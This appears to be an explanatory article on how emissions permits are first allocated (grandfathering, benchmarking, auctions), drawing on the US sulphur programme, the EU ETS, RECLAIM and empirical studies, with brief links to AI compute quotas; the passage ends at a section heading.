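# Allocating permits by past use: emissions trading and the design of AI compute quotas

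## What is cap-and-trade, and how were the first permits handed out?

Cap-and-trade, or emissions trading, limits the total amount of something that many firms use or release. A government fixes the total (the cap), issues permits that add up to it, and lets the holders buy and sell them. The best-known schemes cover air pollution. The United States began with sulphur dioxide from power stations in the 1990s, and the European Union has run its Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) for carbon dioxide since 2005. Before these caps, firms emitted without paying. Afterwards, they needed a permit for every tonne, permits had a price, and governments had to decide who would get the first ones. Both the US and the EU gave nearly all of them free to firms that were already polluting. A government that capped the computing power used to train AI models would also have to decide who gets the first permits.

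A permit is the right to use one unit of the capped quantity, usually one tonne of emissions. American and European law call it an "allowance"; in EU law, "permit" means the licence an installation needs to operate. After each year ends, a firm hands over, or surrenders, one permit for each tonne it emitted, and the regulator cancels them. A firm pays a fine if it has too few permits and can sell any it has left over.

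Suppose two power plants, Old and New, each produce 100 units of electricity a year. Old emits 120 tonnes and New emits 80. The government caps their combined emissions at 160 tonnes, so they must cut 40. Old can cut up to 40 tonnes at €10 each by changing its fuel. New made its cheap cuts years ago, and further cuts cost €40 a tonne. The government gives Old 96 permits and New 64. Without trade, Old cuts 24 tonnes for €240 and New cuts 16 for €640, for a total of €880. With trade, Old cuts all 40 tonnes for €400 and sells its 16 spare permits to New. At €25 a permit, New pays €400 instead of €640, and Old's receipts cover the whole cost of its cuts. Total emissions are 160 tonnes either way.

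### Four ways to hand out permits

The split of 96 and 64 comes from grandfathering, which means giving out free permits in proportion to each holder's use in a past period, called the baseline. Old produced 60% of the baseline emissions, so it gets 60% of the permits. The regulator needs only a record of past emissions, and both plants face the same 20% reduction. The drawback is that the largest polluter gets the most permits. If Old had changed its fuel before the baseline year, it would have received 80 permits instead of 96.

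Under benchmarking, a plant's free permits equal its output multiplied by a standard emission rate, regardless of how much the plant itself emitted. With a standard of 0.8 tonnes per unit, Old and New get 80 permits each. New has exactly as many as it needs, while Old must cut 40 tonnes or buy more permits. The dispute is then about how strict the standard should be and whether plants that burn different fuels should share one.

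Updating means recalculating free permits from recent activity, and a government can combine it with either formula. Suppose Old's output falls to 75 units and New's rises to 125. If the baseline is fixed, both keep their 80 permits. If the government updates the benchmark calculation, Old's next allocation is 60 and New's is 100, so each extra unit of electricity produced now brings 0.8 of a permit later.

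In an auction, the government sells the permits to bidders. Once Old has made its cuts, each plant buys 80 permits at €25 apiece, and the government takes in €4,000. Economists call that €4,000 the scarcity rent, the value that the permits have only because the cap makes them scarce. The rent exists under all four rules.

| Rule | Old | New | Who holds the €4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | 96 free | 64 free | Old €2,400, New €1,600 |
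| Benchmarking | 80 free | 80 free | Old €2,000, New €2,000 |
| Updating, after output shifts | 60 free | 100 free | Old €1,500, New €2,500 |
| Auctioning | buys 80 | buys 80 | the government |

### The American sulphur programme

Real formulas are rarely this pure, and the first large one was a hybrid. In 1990 the U.S. Congress passed *Title IV-Acid Deposition Control*, which capped sulphur dioxide from power stations, the main source of acid rain. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) describes the programme's two phases. The first began in 1995 and covered the 263 most polluting coal-fired units, almost all east of the Mississippi. The second began in 2000 and covered about 3,200 units, nearly the whole fossil-fuel fleet, under a cap of 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level.

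Each unit's baseline was its average annual fuel use in 1985, 1986 and 1987, in millions of British thermal units of heat (mmBtu). The basic rule for the first phase multiplied this by a standard emission rate of 2.5 pounds of sulphur dioxide per mmBtu, and divided by 2,000 to turn pounds into American tons:

permits per year = baseline fuel use × 2.5 ÷ 2,000

A unit that had burned 20 million mmBtu of fuel a year would get 25,000 permits. Under the U.S. Code, the second phase lowered the rate to 1.20 pounds per mmBtu for the larger and dirtier units, so the same unit would get 12,000.

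The fuel figure came from the unit's own history, as in grandfathering, but the emission rate was the same for every unit. Two boilers that had burned the same amount of fuel got the same number of permits, even if one had emitted 5 pounds per mmBtu and the other 3. But because permits were based on fuel burned rather than electricity produced, a plant that wasted heat got more permits per kilowatt-hour than an efficient one.

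Congress wrote each unit's first-phase allocation into the statute. One unit at the Gavin plant in Ohio got 80,560 permits a year, while one at Miami Fort, in the same state, got 760. In *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy* (1998), Joskow and Schmalensee put the first-phase total at roughly 5.7 million permits a year and found significant departures from the basic formula, the most important designed to favour high-sulphur coal from the eastern states. Congress also gave an extra 200,000 permits a year to listed units in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio, excluding three named plants. The second-phase allocation rules had about 30 separate provisions. Lobbying clearly shaped the result, but it did not simply reward the strongest coal interests. Joskow and Schmalensee calculated that the states producing and burning high-sulphur coal received fewer permits than they would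 have under plausible simpler formulas.

Joskow and Schmalensee report that the permits were expected to be worth about $5 billion a year once the programme was in full operation. According to Schmalensee and Stavins, Congress gave them away because utilities and their customers' representatives would have fought an auction, and because free permits helped win political support. Policymakers also assumed that the value would reach customers, since regulators set electricity prices according to the utilities' costs. In Europe, where many power companies could charge market prices, free permits brought windfall profits.

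Congress defined each permit as a limited authorization that the government may restrict or end, not as property. Joskow and Schmalensee note that in other respects everyone treated the permits as property, and that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allocated them for years beyond 2010 to give firms confidence that the permits would last.

The programme also included a small auction. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, the EPA withholds 2.8% of the permits and sells them each year to the highest bidders, with no minimum price. EPA's *Frequent Questions about the Acid Rain Program Allowance Auction* gives the amounts withheld as 150,000 permits a year in the first phase and 250,000 in the second. Independent power producers and fast-growing utilities had wanted an auction. New units generally received no free permits and had to obtain them from others. According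 to Joskow and Schmalensee, these companies feared that no active market would emerge, and claims during the debates on the bill that utilities would hoard permits had strengthened that fear. The EPA (2026) still says the auction's purpose is to provide a price signal and a public source of permits for new utilities.

But the EPA passes the auction proceeds back to the owners of the units from which it withheld the permits. The auction therefore gave newcomers a place to buy permits without moving any of the scarcity rent to the public, and it left the distribution of wealth almost as it was under the free allocation.

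The cap worked. Schmalensee and Stavins report that power-station emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004 and 5.1 million in 2010, with nearly complete compliance. But the permit market virtually collapsed because of court decisions and the regulations that followed them. EPA's *2026 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2026) records that 250,000 permits received no bids at the auction of 31 March 2026.

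### Europe's first two phases

The European Union (EU) borrowed the American idea but left allocation to its member states. *Directive 2003/87/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003) set up a trial period from 2005 to 2007 and a second period from 2008 to 2012. Each government had to write a national allocation plan, stating how many permits it would issue in total and how it would divide them among its installations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could reject a plan within three months. The European cap was thus the sum of the national totals.

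This arrangement gave governments a reason to issue too many permits, because a permit issued in one country was valid in all the others. A government that did so gave its own firms extra permits to sell abroad, while all the countries bore the effects of the weaker cap. The Commission's power of rejection was the check on this.

The directive also required governments to give away at least 95% of permits in the first period and at least 90% in the second, and sell no more than the remainder. They usually gave permits away by grandfathering. According to *No more free lunch* (Pellerin-Carlin, Vangenechten et al., 2022), this meant that installations received permits equal to their historical emissions, and governments chose the method because it was simple.

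Allocating permits by past use was simple only where records of that use existed. The American scheme calculated its baseline from fuel records that utilities had already filed with the Department of Energy. Joskow and Schmalensee mention the lack of comparable data on factories and other sources when they explain why the scheme left those out. European governments had to cover factories as well as power stations, and they had to do it quickly. The directive dates from October 2003, the first plans were due by the end of March 2004, and trading began in January 2005. C2ES (2009), an American climate policy centre, attributes the weak first caps to missing baseline data, the need to set separate targets in 25 countries, and the short time for preparation.

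Nobody knew how weak the caps were until firms reported their emissions. Installations had to surrender permits by 30 April for the previous calendar year, so the first real figures arrived in the spring of 2006. On Monday 24 April a permit cost €29.20. The next day the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced that their 2005 emissions were 7% and 15% below the permits they had issued, and the price fell by about 10%. France and the Walloon region of Belgium then reported similar surpluses, and Spain reported a smaller shortage than traders had expected. By Friday 28 April the price was €13.35, 54% lower than on Monday, according to *Over-Allocation or Abatement?* (Ellerman and Buchner, 2006).

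The full data for 2005 showed permits for 2,087.9 million tonnes against emissions of 2,006.6 million, a surplus of 3.9%. The balance varied widely between countries. Lithuania's installations had a surplus equal to 51% of their allocation, and Poland's had one of nearly 13%. British installations emitted almost 18% more than their allocation and had to obtain permits for 36 million tonnes elsewhere.

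The surplus did not prove over-allocation, though many observers thought it did. Ellerman and Buchner pointed out that a firm can also end the year with spare permits because it cut emissions in order to sell them, or because of a mild winter or poor sales. They proposed using the word "over-allocation" only when a government issues more permits than firms would have used without the scheme, which can only be estimated. Lithuania looked like a clear case, since only three of its installations were short of permits. For Europe as a whole, a surplus of 4% could partly reflect real cuts, made while permits were expensive. Ellerman and Buchner (2008) reported in *Over-allocation or abatement?* that the surplus was about 3% with a second year of data.

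The price settled near €15 for the summer of 2006, so traders still thought the permits had value. The price fell to almost nothing during 2007 because firms could not carry permits from the trial period into the second one, which made any surplus left at the end of the year useless.

From 2008 firms could keep unused permits indefinitely. The fine for each missing tonne rose from €40 to €100, and firms still had to surrender the missing permits the following year. The allocation method changed much less. Pellerin-Carlin and colleagues point out that an allocation based on a historical period cannot adjust to a shock such as the 2009 recession. When production fell, firms kept permits for goods they were no longer making. Bruegel's *Europe's emissions trading system is an ally, not an enemy* (2026) describes both trading periods as over-allocated. Auctioning became the normal method for power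 stations only in 2013.

### Training compute and a compute cap

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model or, more loosely, the chip capacity that supplies them. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, running for 90 days at 40% of that speed, carry out about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A compute cap limits the total that a group of firms or states may use in a given period, and a compute quota is one member's share of that total. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why a regulator could measure compute. Anyone can copy data, algorithms or a trained model, but chips are physical objects. A handful of companies dominate key steps in making them, and large training runs often need thousands of them together in data centres that use a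 lot of power. The paper also discusses an international registry of AI chips.

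## Does it matter for efficiency who receives the permits first?

Grandfathering, benchmarking and auctioning gave the €4,000 of scarcity rent to different owners in the example of Old and New, but Old made all the cuts each time. Economists call this the independence property. If firms can trade permits freely, who ends up using the permits does not depend on who received them first. When the property holds, a government can hand out permits to win votes or to be fair, and firms will still meet the cap at the lowest cost. A poor split makes the cap more expensive to meet if the property fails.

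The idea that efficiency need not depend on who receives the permits first goes back to Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). In one of its examples, a rancher's cattle trample a neighbouring farmer's crops. The rancher keeps fewer cattle if the law makes him pay for the damage, but if the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer can pay him to keep fewer. As long as bargaining costs nothing, the herd ends up the same size either way, and the law determines only who pays whom. David Montgomery's *Markets in Licenses and Efficient Pollution Control Programs* (1972) proved that a competitive market in pollution permits can reach the lowest total cost from any initial distribution. Meng and Thivierge (2022), in *Do environmental markets improve allocative efficiency?*, explain why regulators liked this result. To meet a target at the lowest cost by direct orders, a regulator would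 have to know how much it costs each polluter to cut emissions, whereas with a permit market it only has to set the cap.

### Why the first owner drops out

Firms A and B each emit 100 tonnes, and the government caps their combined emissions at 120, so together they must cut 80. Once a firm has cut q tonnes, the cost of cutting one more, called the marginal abatement cost, is €q for A and €3q for B. Adding up these costs gives a total of €q²/2 for A and €3q²/2 for B.

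Suppose each firm gets 60 permits and may not trade. Both cut 40 tonnes, which costs A €800 and B €2,400, or €3,200 together. A's last tonne cost €40 and B's cost €120, so shifting a tonne of cuts from B to A would save about €80. Further shifts save money until the two marginal costs are equal at €60, when A cuts 60 tonnes and B cuts 20. A's cuts then cost €1,800 and B's €600, a total of €2,400.

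A market reaches this outcome without anyone planning it. At a permit price of p, each firm cuts as long as the next tonne costs less than p. Firm A therefore cuts p tonnes and firm B cuts p/3. The cuts must add up to 80 tonnes, so p + p/3 = 80 and the price is €60.

The number of free permits each firm received does not appear in that calculation. A firm that uses a free permit gives up the €60 it could have sold it for, so using it costs as much as buying one. If a firm receives *a* free permits and cuts q tonnes at a cost of C(q), it pays in total

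C(q) + p × (100 − q − a)

The firm minimises this sum by cutting until its marginal cost equals p. The free permits are worth p × a, which does not depend on q, so receiving them is like receiving a cheque from the government.

| Free permits (A / B) | Trade | A's net cost | B's net cost | Government receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 60 | A sells 20 | €600 | €1,800 | nothing |
| 120 / 0 | A sells 80 | gains €3,000 | €5,400 | nothing |
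| 0 / 120 | B sells 40 | €4,200 | gains €1,800 | nothing |
| 0 / 0, auction | A buys 40, B buys 80 | €4,200 | €5,400 | €7,200 |

In every row, A cuts 60 tonnes and B cuts 20, at a total cost to society of €2,400. But depending on the initial allocation, B could lose as much as €5,400 or gain as much as €1,800. This is why firms lobby so hard over the allocation even though, in theory, it doesn't affect efficiency.

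The argument holds only if p × a is fixed. In *Allocation matters*, Neuhoff, Keats and colleagues (2005) describe the form of grandfathering that meets this condition. The government allocates permits once, based on a historical period, for a long time ahead. Newcomers get none, and plants that close keep theirs. Neuhoff and colleagues judge this as efficient as an auction, though it distributes the rent differently, and cite the American sulphur programme as a successful case. European governments instead allocated permits again every few years and usually stopped giving them to closed plants, so a firm's decisions could change its *a*.

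The other conditions are that firms can trade permits at no cost and that no firm is large enough to move the price.

### When trading costs money

Suppose A and B pay a broker €8 for every permit that changes hands. When A is the seller, they stop trading once B's marginal cost is only €8 above A's. A then cuts 58 tonnes and B cuts 22, whether they start with 60 permits each or A starts with all 120. If B starts with all the permits, A has to buy, and they stop trading once A's marginal cost is only €8 above B's. A then cuts 62 tonnes and B cuts 18. In all three cases the cuts cost €2,408, only €8 more than the minimum, and the fees are extra.

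In *Transaction Costs and Tradeable Permits* (1995), Robert Stavins showed that the first allocation matters much more when the cost of trading one more permit changes with the volume. Suppose this cost starts near zero and rises by €1 with each permit traded, perhaps because a firm has to look harder for each new partner. If A and B start with 60 permits each, they trade 16, and the cuts cost €2,432. If A starts with all 120, it sells only 64. A then cuts 44 tonnes and B cuts 36, at a cost of €2,912. B emits 64 tonnes, compared with 76 when it started with 60 permits, because a firm that gets more permits pollutes more when trading costs rise this way. If large volumes bring discounts, a firm that gets more permits pollutes less, because a firm that starts far from what it needs pays less for each additional trade.

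A fixed charge per trade burdens small firms most. A plant that would gain €100 from trading will not pay €150 to do it, so it adjusts its emissions to match the permits it received.

Trading permits has significant costs. Southern California's Regional Clean Air Incentives Market (RECLAIM), which opened in 1994, lets factories in and around Los Angeles trade permits for nitrogen oxides, a cause of smog. At first, firms had to find their own trading partners. Early brokers charged $150 per trade plus 3.5% of its value (Fowlie and Perloff, 2008, *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs*). By 2002, market participants put brokers' fees at 1% to 3%. Before trading, a firm also had to learn how the market worked and find out what cutting its own emissions would cost. By 2003, 12% of the facilities had never traded.

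Uncertainty adds to these costs. Juan-Pablo Montero showed in 1997 that if firms doubt whether the regulator will approve a trade, emissions can depend on the first allocation even when each permit costs the same to trade. Firms in RECLAIM had reasons for doubt, because the regulator made 17 substantive changes to the rules after 1994 and clients repeatedly sued one of the main brokers for failing to deliver permits they had paid for.

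In July 2008 a US federal appeals court ruled against the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which would have been the country's largest cap-and-trade programme. The EPA had assumed that the first allocation of permits would not affect final emissions. The court said this would be true only if trading costs were small, which it thought unlikely.

### A firm large enough to move the price

*Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (Robert Hahn, 1984) drops the assumption that every firm is small. Let A be one large firm, and let B now stand for many small firms that take the price as given. A can raise the price by selling fewer permits, or lower it by buying fewer. At each price p, the small firms take the permits they want and leave e(p) for A to use. This number rises with the price because the small firms buy fewer permits at higher prices.

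Now suppose A raises the price by €1. It keeps e′ more permits for its own use, where e′ is the rate at which e(p) rises. Each of these saves A the cost of cutting a tonne, its marginal abatement cost (MAC), but A forgoes the price p it could have sold the permit for. On the a − e permits that A still sells, it earns €1 more apiece. A stops raising the price when the loss on the first group equals the gain on the second:

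(p − MAC) × e′ = a − e

If A receives exactly as many permits as it will use, the right-hand side is zero, its marginal cost equals the price, and the market works as Montgomery described. If A receives more, it is a seller. It then holds permits back, cuts too little, and leaves the small firms to make expensive cuts. If it receives fewer, it is a buyer and does the reverse, cutting more than it should in order to keep the price down. With the cost curves used above, the results are:

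| A's free permits | Permit price | A cuts | Small firms cut | Total cost of cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | €15 | 75 | 5 | €2,850 |
| 40 | €60 | 60 | 20 | €2,400 |
| 75 | €105 | 45 | 35 | €2,850 |
| 110 | €150 | 30 | 50 | €4,200 |

In the last row the cuts cost more than the €3,200 that A and B paid when each had 60 permits and could not trade. So when one firm has market power, who receives the permits affects efficiency as well as wealth. A regulator could restore the lowest cost by giving A exactly 40 permits, but to find that number it would have to know every firm's costs, and the appeal of a permit market was that the regulator didn't need to know them.

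An auction does not solve the problem either. If the government sells all 120 permits at a single price, A starts with none and acts as a large buyer. It bids for about 23 permits instead of 40, the price falls below €9, and the cuts cost nearly €3,000.

So far A cares only about its own costs of compliance. In *Exclusionary Manipulation of Markets for Pollution Rights* (1989), Walter Misiolek and Harold Elder considered a large firm that also competes with the small ones for customers. A higher permit price raises its rivals' costs, and some of their customers move to A. Suppose each €1 on the permit price brings A an extra €g of profit in this way. The condition becomes

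(p − MAC) × e′ = a + g − e

A now behaves as if it had g more permits than it has. If g is 35, giving A 40 free permits, which was efficient before, leads to a price of €105. A buys 15 permits that it would not have bought on cost grounds alone, and its rivals have to cut 35 tonnes instead of 20. But if A receives only 5 free permits, its wish to hurt its rivals offsets its wish to buy cheaply, and the price returns to the efficient €60.

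Electricity companies can gain from a high permit price even if no customer changes supplier. In simulations by Neuhoff and colleagues, a permit price of €20 per tonne raised electricity prices by €10 to €16 per megawatt-hour in countries with competitive markets. An efficient gas plant emits about 0.36 tonnes per megawatt-hour, so its permits cost €7.20 per megawatt-hour, and its owner gains even if it has to buy them all. A large company with many such plants would therefore want permits to be expensive although it is a buyer, which Hahn's original condition rules out. To act on this motive, it would need to be large enough in the permit market to move the price, but it would not need control over the electricity market. Power stations produced about two thirds of the emissions in the EU scheme, so the motive was widespread there, but this does not show that any single European company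 was big enough to act on it.

Some electricity generators in California apparently used their RECLAIM permit purchases to push up power prices during the state's electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001. Fowlie and Perloff cite strong evidence of this from Jonathan Kolstad and Frank Wolak (2003). Permit prices jumped as well. In January 2001 the regulator took the generators out of the market and charged them $7.50 for each pound of nitrogen oxides above their allocation. RECLAIM started with 392 facilities, many more than the handful of companies that train the largest AI models.

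### What the government does with auction money

Even in a market that works perfectly, auctioning permits can have an advantage over giving them away. How permits are first allocated doesn't change the cost of the cuts, but it does determine who gets the permits' value, or scarcity rent. Most governments raise money by taxing work and profits, which discourages both. If a government sells permits, it can use the proceeds to lower those taxes, a policy economists call revenue recycling.

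In the example of A and B, the auction raised €7,200. If each euro of income tax costs the economy an additional 30 cents in lost work and investment (the real figure varies by country and tax), cutting income tax by €7,200 saves the economy €2,160. That is almost as much as the €2,400 cost of the emission cuts. Free permits bring no such saving, although A and B each cut as many tonnes as they do under the auction.

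Both rules also have an effect in the other direction. Permit costs make goods more expensive, so wages buy less, which discourages work much as a higher income tax would. If the government auctions the permits, it can use the revenue to offset this effect. If it gives them away, prices still rise, but the revenue goes to shareholders. Meng and Thivierge list existing income taxes among the distortions that can reduce the savings from a permit market or turn them into losses.

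At €20 a permit, the EU permits for 2005 were worth about €42 billion. Neuhoff and colleagues recommended phasing out free allocation in Europe, partly because governments could use auction revenue to reduce taxes on industry. A government that instead spends the revenue on something of little value, or returns it in equal payments to every citizen, does not get the efficiency gain from lower tax rates, though fairness may be a good reason for equal payments.

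### A test with random allocation in Los Angeles

Ordinary data make it hard to test whether emissions are independent of the initial allocation. Large polluters usually get more permits, so permits and emissions rise together whether or not the permits affect emissions. In *The Effect of Pollution Permit Allocations on Firm-Level Emissions*, Fowlie and Perloff (2004) concluded from RECLAIM data that initial allocations did influence emissions, and more strongly at firms with high trading costs. Four years later, with a better method, they no longer found an effect.

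The ordinary comparison misleads because of how RECLAIM allocated permits. At the outset, the regulator fixed each facility's free permits from 1994 to 2010. It calculated the starting amount from a standard emission rate and past fuel use, and let each facility use its busiest year between 1989 and 1992. It based the amount for 2000 on how far it thought the facility could feasibly cut emissions. Facilities where cuts were expensive therefore got more permits, and they would probably have emitted more anyway.

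But the regulator assigned facilities at random to two groups, one with a compliance year from January to December and the other from July to June. It feared that if all firms had the same compliance year, they would all trade in its last few weeks and make the price jump. Allocations shrank at the start of each compliance year, so from January to June the first group had already taken its annual reduction while the second still had its previous, larger allocation. In the data that Fowlie and Perloff used in 2008, the second group received 13% more permits in those months, for reasons unrelated to the facilities themselves. If the number of permits a facility received affected its emissions, the second group should have emitted more in the first half of each year.

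Receiving more permits had no measurable effect on a facility's emissions. In an ordinary regression, a facility with 10% more permits emitted 4% to 5% more. When Fowlie and Perloff used only the differences created by the lottery, they estimated that 10% more permits reduced emissions by 0.8% in one version and 4.2% in the other, but neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. The ordinary correlation also disappeared in 2001 to 2003, when every facility's allocation shrank at the same rate and no longer depended on expected costs, although with so little data that estimate was very rough.

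The study failed to reject independence, which is weaker than finding that independence holds. For the version that covers 358 facilities, the standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 9.7% to a rise of 1.3%, which excludes the 4% to 5% effect of the ordinary regression. For the version that controls for energy prices and wages, with 261 facilities, the interval runs from a fall of 7.9% to a rise of 6.3%, which is wide enough to include a substantial effect. *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs* (Fowlie and Perloff, 2013) is the published version of the study. *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, gives the sample as 376 firms and the difference in permits as 15%. It also warns that the errors were too large to rule out every economically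 significant effect.

The lottery was also a narrow test, because it changed the timing of a facility's permits within the year, not the total over the life of the scheme. A firm could use a permit at any point in its twelve-month cycle, so even a firm that never traded might not have reacted to a difference between quarters. Fowlie and Perloff repeated the analysis with annual figures to deal with this, but the lottery explained too little of the variation in annual permits to give a useful answer. As they acknowledge, their test cannot show whether a generous allocation over 16 years leads a firm to delay buying cleaner equipment, or whether an unequal one gives anyone market power.

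Even when the final use of permits doesn't depend on who received them first, it may not be the cheapest. With the €8 broker's fee, two different splits led to the same final use, but a cheaper one was possible. Meng and Thivierge studied cost more directly by comparing how much revenue factories earned per unit of nitrogen oxides. If one factory earns far more from an extra pound of emissions than another, both could gain from a trade. After allowing for other differences between factories, they measured whether these gaps narrowed once a permit market had opened. For RECLAIM, they estimate that the allocation of emissions became 10 percentage points more efficient on average in the six years after the cap began to bind. For the NOx Budget Program, a summer-only market in the eastern United States, they detected no improvement. RECLAIM had replaced older rules for individual plants, but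 the eastern programme left such rules in place, and Meng and Thivierge suspect that they kept limiting what plants could trade.

### European power stations that lost their free permits

A bigger change than six months of extra permits came in 2013, when most European power companies stopped receiving free permits and had to buy them. An exception known as the 10c rule let ten member states with lower incomes or poor connections to the European grid keep giving free permits to their power companies, and eight did so, including Poland, Romania and the Czech Republic. Zaklan (2023), in *Coase and Cap-and-Trade*, compared companies that lost their free permits with companies in those eight countries. The paper uses a method called difference-in-differences, in which the gap between the two groups' changes in emissions after 2013 is the estimated effect of the new rule. The estimate is valid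 only if the two groups' emissions would otherwise have changed in parallel.

*Coase and Cap-and-Trade*, a presentation of the study in Zaklan (2021), covers 385 coal and gas power producers from 2009 to 2017. Of these, 304 were in countries that ended free allocation. In the raw comparison, their emissions fell by roughly 9% to 13% relative to the others, which seems to contradict the independence of emissions from the initial allocation. But the two groups' emissions had already been following different trends before 2013. Zaklan therefore matched each company with one from the other group whose earlier emissions were similar. In the matched sample, the estimated fall was about 5%, too small to distinguish from zero.

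The companies' trading fits the theory better than the emissions figures alone do. Companies that lost free permits bought about 381,000 more permits a year on average than the comparison group. They replaced the missing permits, as firms A and B would have done, instead of cutting output or changing fuel.

Small companies, which Zaklan defined as the quarter of each group with the lowest emissions in 2009, seemed to behave differently. Those that lost their permits cut emissions by about 17% and did not buy noticeably more permits, while larger companies showed no clear change. One possible reason is trading costs, which research cited by Zaklan puts at roughly €0.50 to €1.50 per permit in the EU market. Another is that managers do not treat a free permit as money. Zaklan cites a 2016 study by Frank Venmans of Belgian industrial firms, which invested more in cutting emissions when they had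 too few permits than when they had some to spare. A manager who followed the textbook would invest the same amount in both cases. Small companies produced less than 1% of the sector's emissions, so their behaviour hardly affected the total.

In *Replication Study of "Coase and cap-and-trade" (Zaklan 2023)*, Coiffard, Deperrois and colleagues (2024) reran the analysis and found no errors in the code. The main result held under most of their changes, but the result for small companies depended on how "small" was defined. Zaklan used the lowest 25% as the cut-off. When the replication team tried other cut-offs between 10% and 40%, the effect was statistically significant only at 15% and 27%, and at 15% the comparison group had just two companies. The original definition also set a different limit for each group, about 41,000 tonnes a year for companies that lost permits and 215,000 for the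 others. With one limit of about 55,000 tonnes for everyone, the estimated effect changed sign and was no longer significant.

Companies in the countries that ended free allocation could still get some free permits for producing heat, and only 21% of them received none from 2013 to 2017. Coiffard and colleagues therefore also grouped companies by the free permits they actually received. Most of these regressions rejected independence, but in an unexpected direction, since companies with few free permits emitted more than the others. Coiffard and colleagues could offer no theoretical reason for this. Part of the result may be arithmetic, because several of the new definitions used free permits as a share of emissions, and that share falls automatically when a company's emissions rise. That cannot explain everything, because a similar result appeared when they grouped companies by how much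 their free allocation had shrunk.

Even the main result does not rule out a real effect, since the 95% interval around Zaklan's matched estimate runs from a fall in emissions of about 17% to a rise of about 8%. Coiffard and colleagues also calculated the standard errors by country instead of by company, because the rule changed for whole countries at once, and this roughly doubled the errors in the full sample. They concluded that the data do not reject independence, but that it is hard to say independence holds. When they estimated the effect year by year in the same sample, they found significantly lower emissions in 2014 and, with weaker evidence, in 2015.

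Another problem is that the power companies in the comparison group had to modernise in return for their free permits under the 10c rule. If modernisation reduced their emissions, it would have hidden a similar fall among the companies that lost their free permits, and the rule change would appear to have had no effect. Zaklan considers the comparison valid despite this condition.

In *Coase and Cap-and-Trade*, a short summary for policymakers, Zaklan concludes that governments can use free permits as a bargaining tool without significantly distorting the market, provided the setting resembles the one in the study. That setting favoured trade, because power companies were probably the most experienced traders in the scheme, and they could buy permits at regular auctions or from thousands of other holders.

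## Why did power companies profit from permits they got free?

European power companies charged more for electricity after the carbon market opened in 2005, even though governments had given them most of their permits free. Customers paid for these free permits, and the companies kept much of the money as windfall profit. As with firms A and B, a company that uses a free permit gives up the money it could have made by selling it. In a competitive market, companies add that loss to their prices.

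### How a free permit raises the price of electricity

A company that uses a free permit gives up the money it could have made by selling it, which economists call an opportunity cost. A gas-fired power plant might burn €40 of fuel and emit 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each megawatt-hour (MWh) it produces. At a permit price of €20 per tonne, each MWh uses up permits worth €8. If the owner got these permits free and sold an MWh for €45, it would have €5 left after paying for fuel. If it left the plant idle and sold the permits, it would have €8. So it refuses any offer below €48, just as it would if it had bought the permits.

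In a wholesale electricity market, companies offer the output of each plant at a price, and the market operator accepts the cheapest offers first until supply meets demand. The most expensive plant needed, called the marginal plant, sets the price paid to all the others.

Suppose customers need 3 MWh, and a nuclear plant, a coal plant and the gas plant each supply 1 MWh. The nuclear plant is the cheapest to run and emits nothing. For its 1 MWh, the coal plant burns €25 of fuel and emits 0.9 tonnes, so it uses permits worth €18. Before the cap, the gas plant sets the price at €40. After the cap, producing 1 MWh costs €43 at the coal plant and €48 at the gas plant, so the gas plant still sets the price, and all three plants receive €48.

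| Plant | Value of permits used | Change in profit if the owner buys all permits | Change in profit if all permits are free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | €0 | +€8 | +€8 |
| Gas | €8 | €0 | +€8 |
| Coal | €18 | −€10 | +€8 |
| All three | €26 | −€2 | +€24 |

The coal plant used to earn €15 above its fuel cost. If its owner has to buy permits, €5 is left, which is €10 less than before. If the permits are free, the plant earns €23, which is €8 more than before. The nuclear plant earns €8 more either way, because it sells at the higher price and needs no permits.

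Customers pay €24 more for the three MWh whether the government auctions the permits or gives them away. An auction brings the government €26 and leaves the owners together €2 worse off, while free allocation brings it nothing and lets the owners keep the whole €24. The nuclear plant would keep its €8 gain even under an auction, because that gain comes from the higher electricity price alone. In *CO2 cost pass-through and windfall profits in the power sector*, Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen (2006) therefore calculated companies' gains from higher prices separately from their gains from free permits.

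### Why the price may rise by less, or by more

Pass-through is the share of the permit cost that appears in the price customers pay. In the example it is 100%, because the marginal plant's permits cost €8 and the price rises by €8. Pass-through can be lower even if every company adds the full value of its permits to its offers.

One reason is that a high permit price can change which plant is marginal. At €40 a permit, an MWh costs €56 from gas and €61 from coal. Coal becomes the marginal plant, and the electricity price rises from €40 to €61. This €21 increase is only 58% of the coal plant's €36 permit cost. Sijm and colleagues call the share of the permit cost that companies add to their offers the add-on rate (here 100%), and the share that ends up in the market price the work-on rate (here 58%).

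Customers may also buy less when the price goes up, so that the market no longer needs its most expensive plants. Hintermann (2016), in *Pass-through of CO2 emission costs to hourly electricity prices in Germany*, gives the rule for a competitive market, which amounts to

pass-through = d ÷ (d + s)

Here d is how far the price must fall before customers buy one more unit, and s is how much the marginal cost rises when the market supplies one more unit. If d is €3 and s is €1, pass-through is 75%. Most households pay a fixed tariff and do not react to the wholesale price in a given hour, so d is very large for electricity and pass-through should be close to 100%.

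A company with market power may pass on less or more than the full cost of its permits. If demand follows a straight line and each unit costs the same to produce, a monopolist passes on half of a cost increase. But if a 1% price rise always reduces sales by 2%, the monopolist's best price is twice its cost, and each €1 of permit cost adds €2 to the price. Full pass-through therefore does not prove that a market is competitive.

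Companies may also choose to add less than the permits' full cost to the price of power. Sijm and colleagues mention that companies may fear governments will intervene if profits look excessive, or may expect that producing more now will earn them more free permits later.

### Evidence from electricity prices

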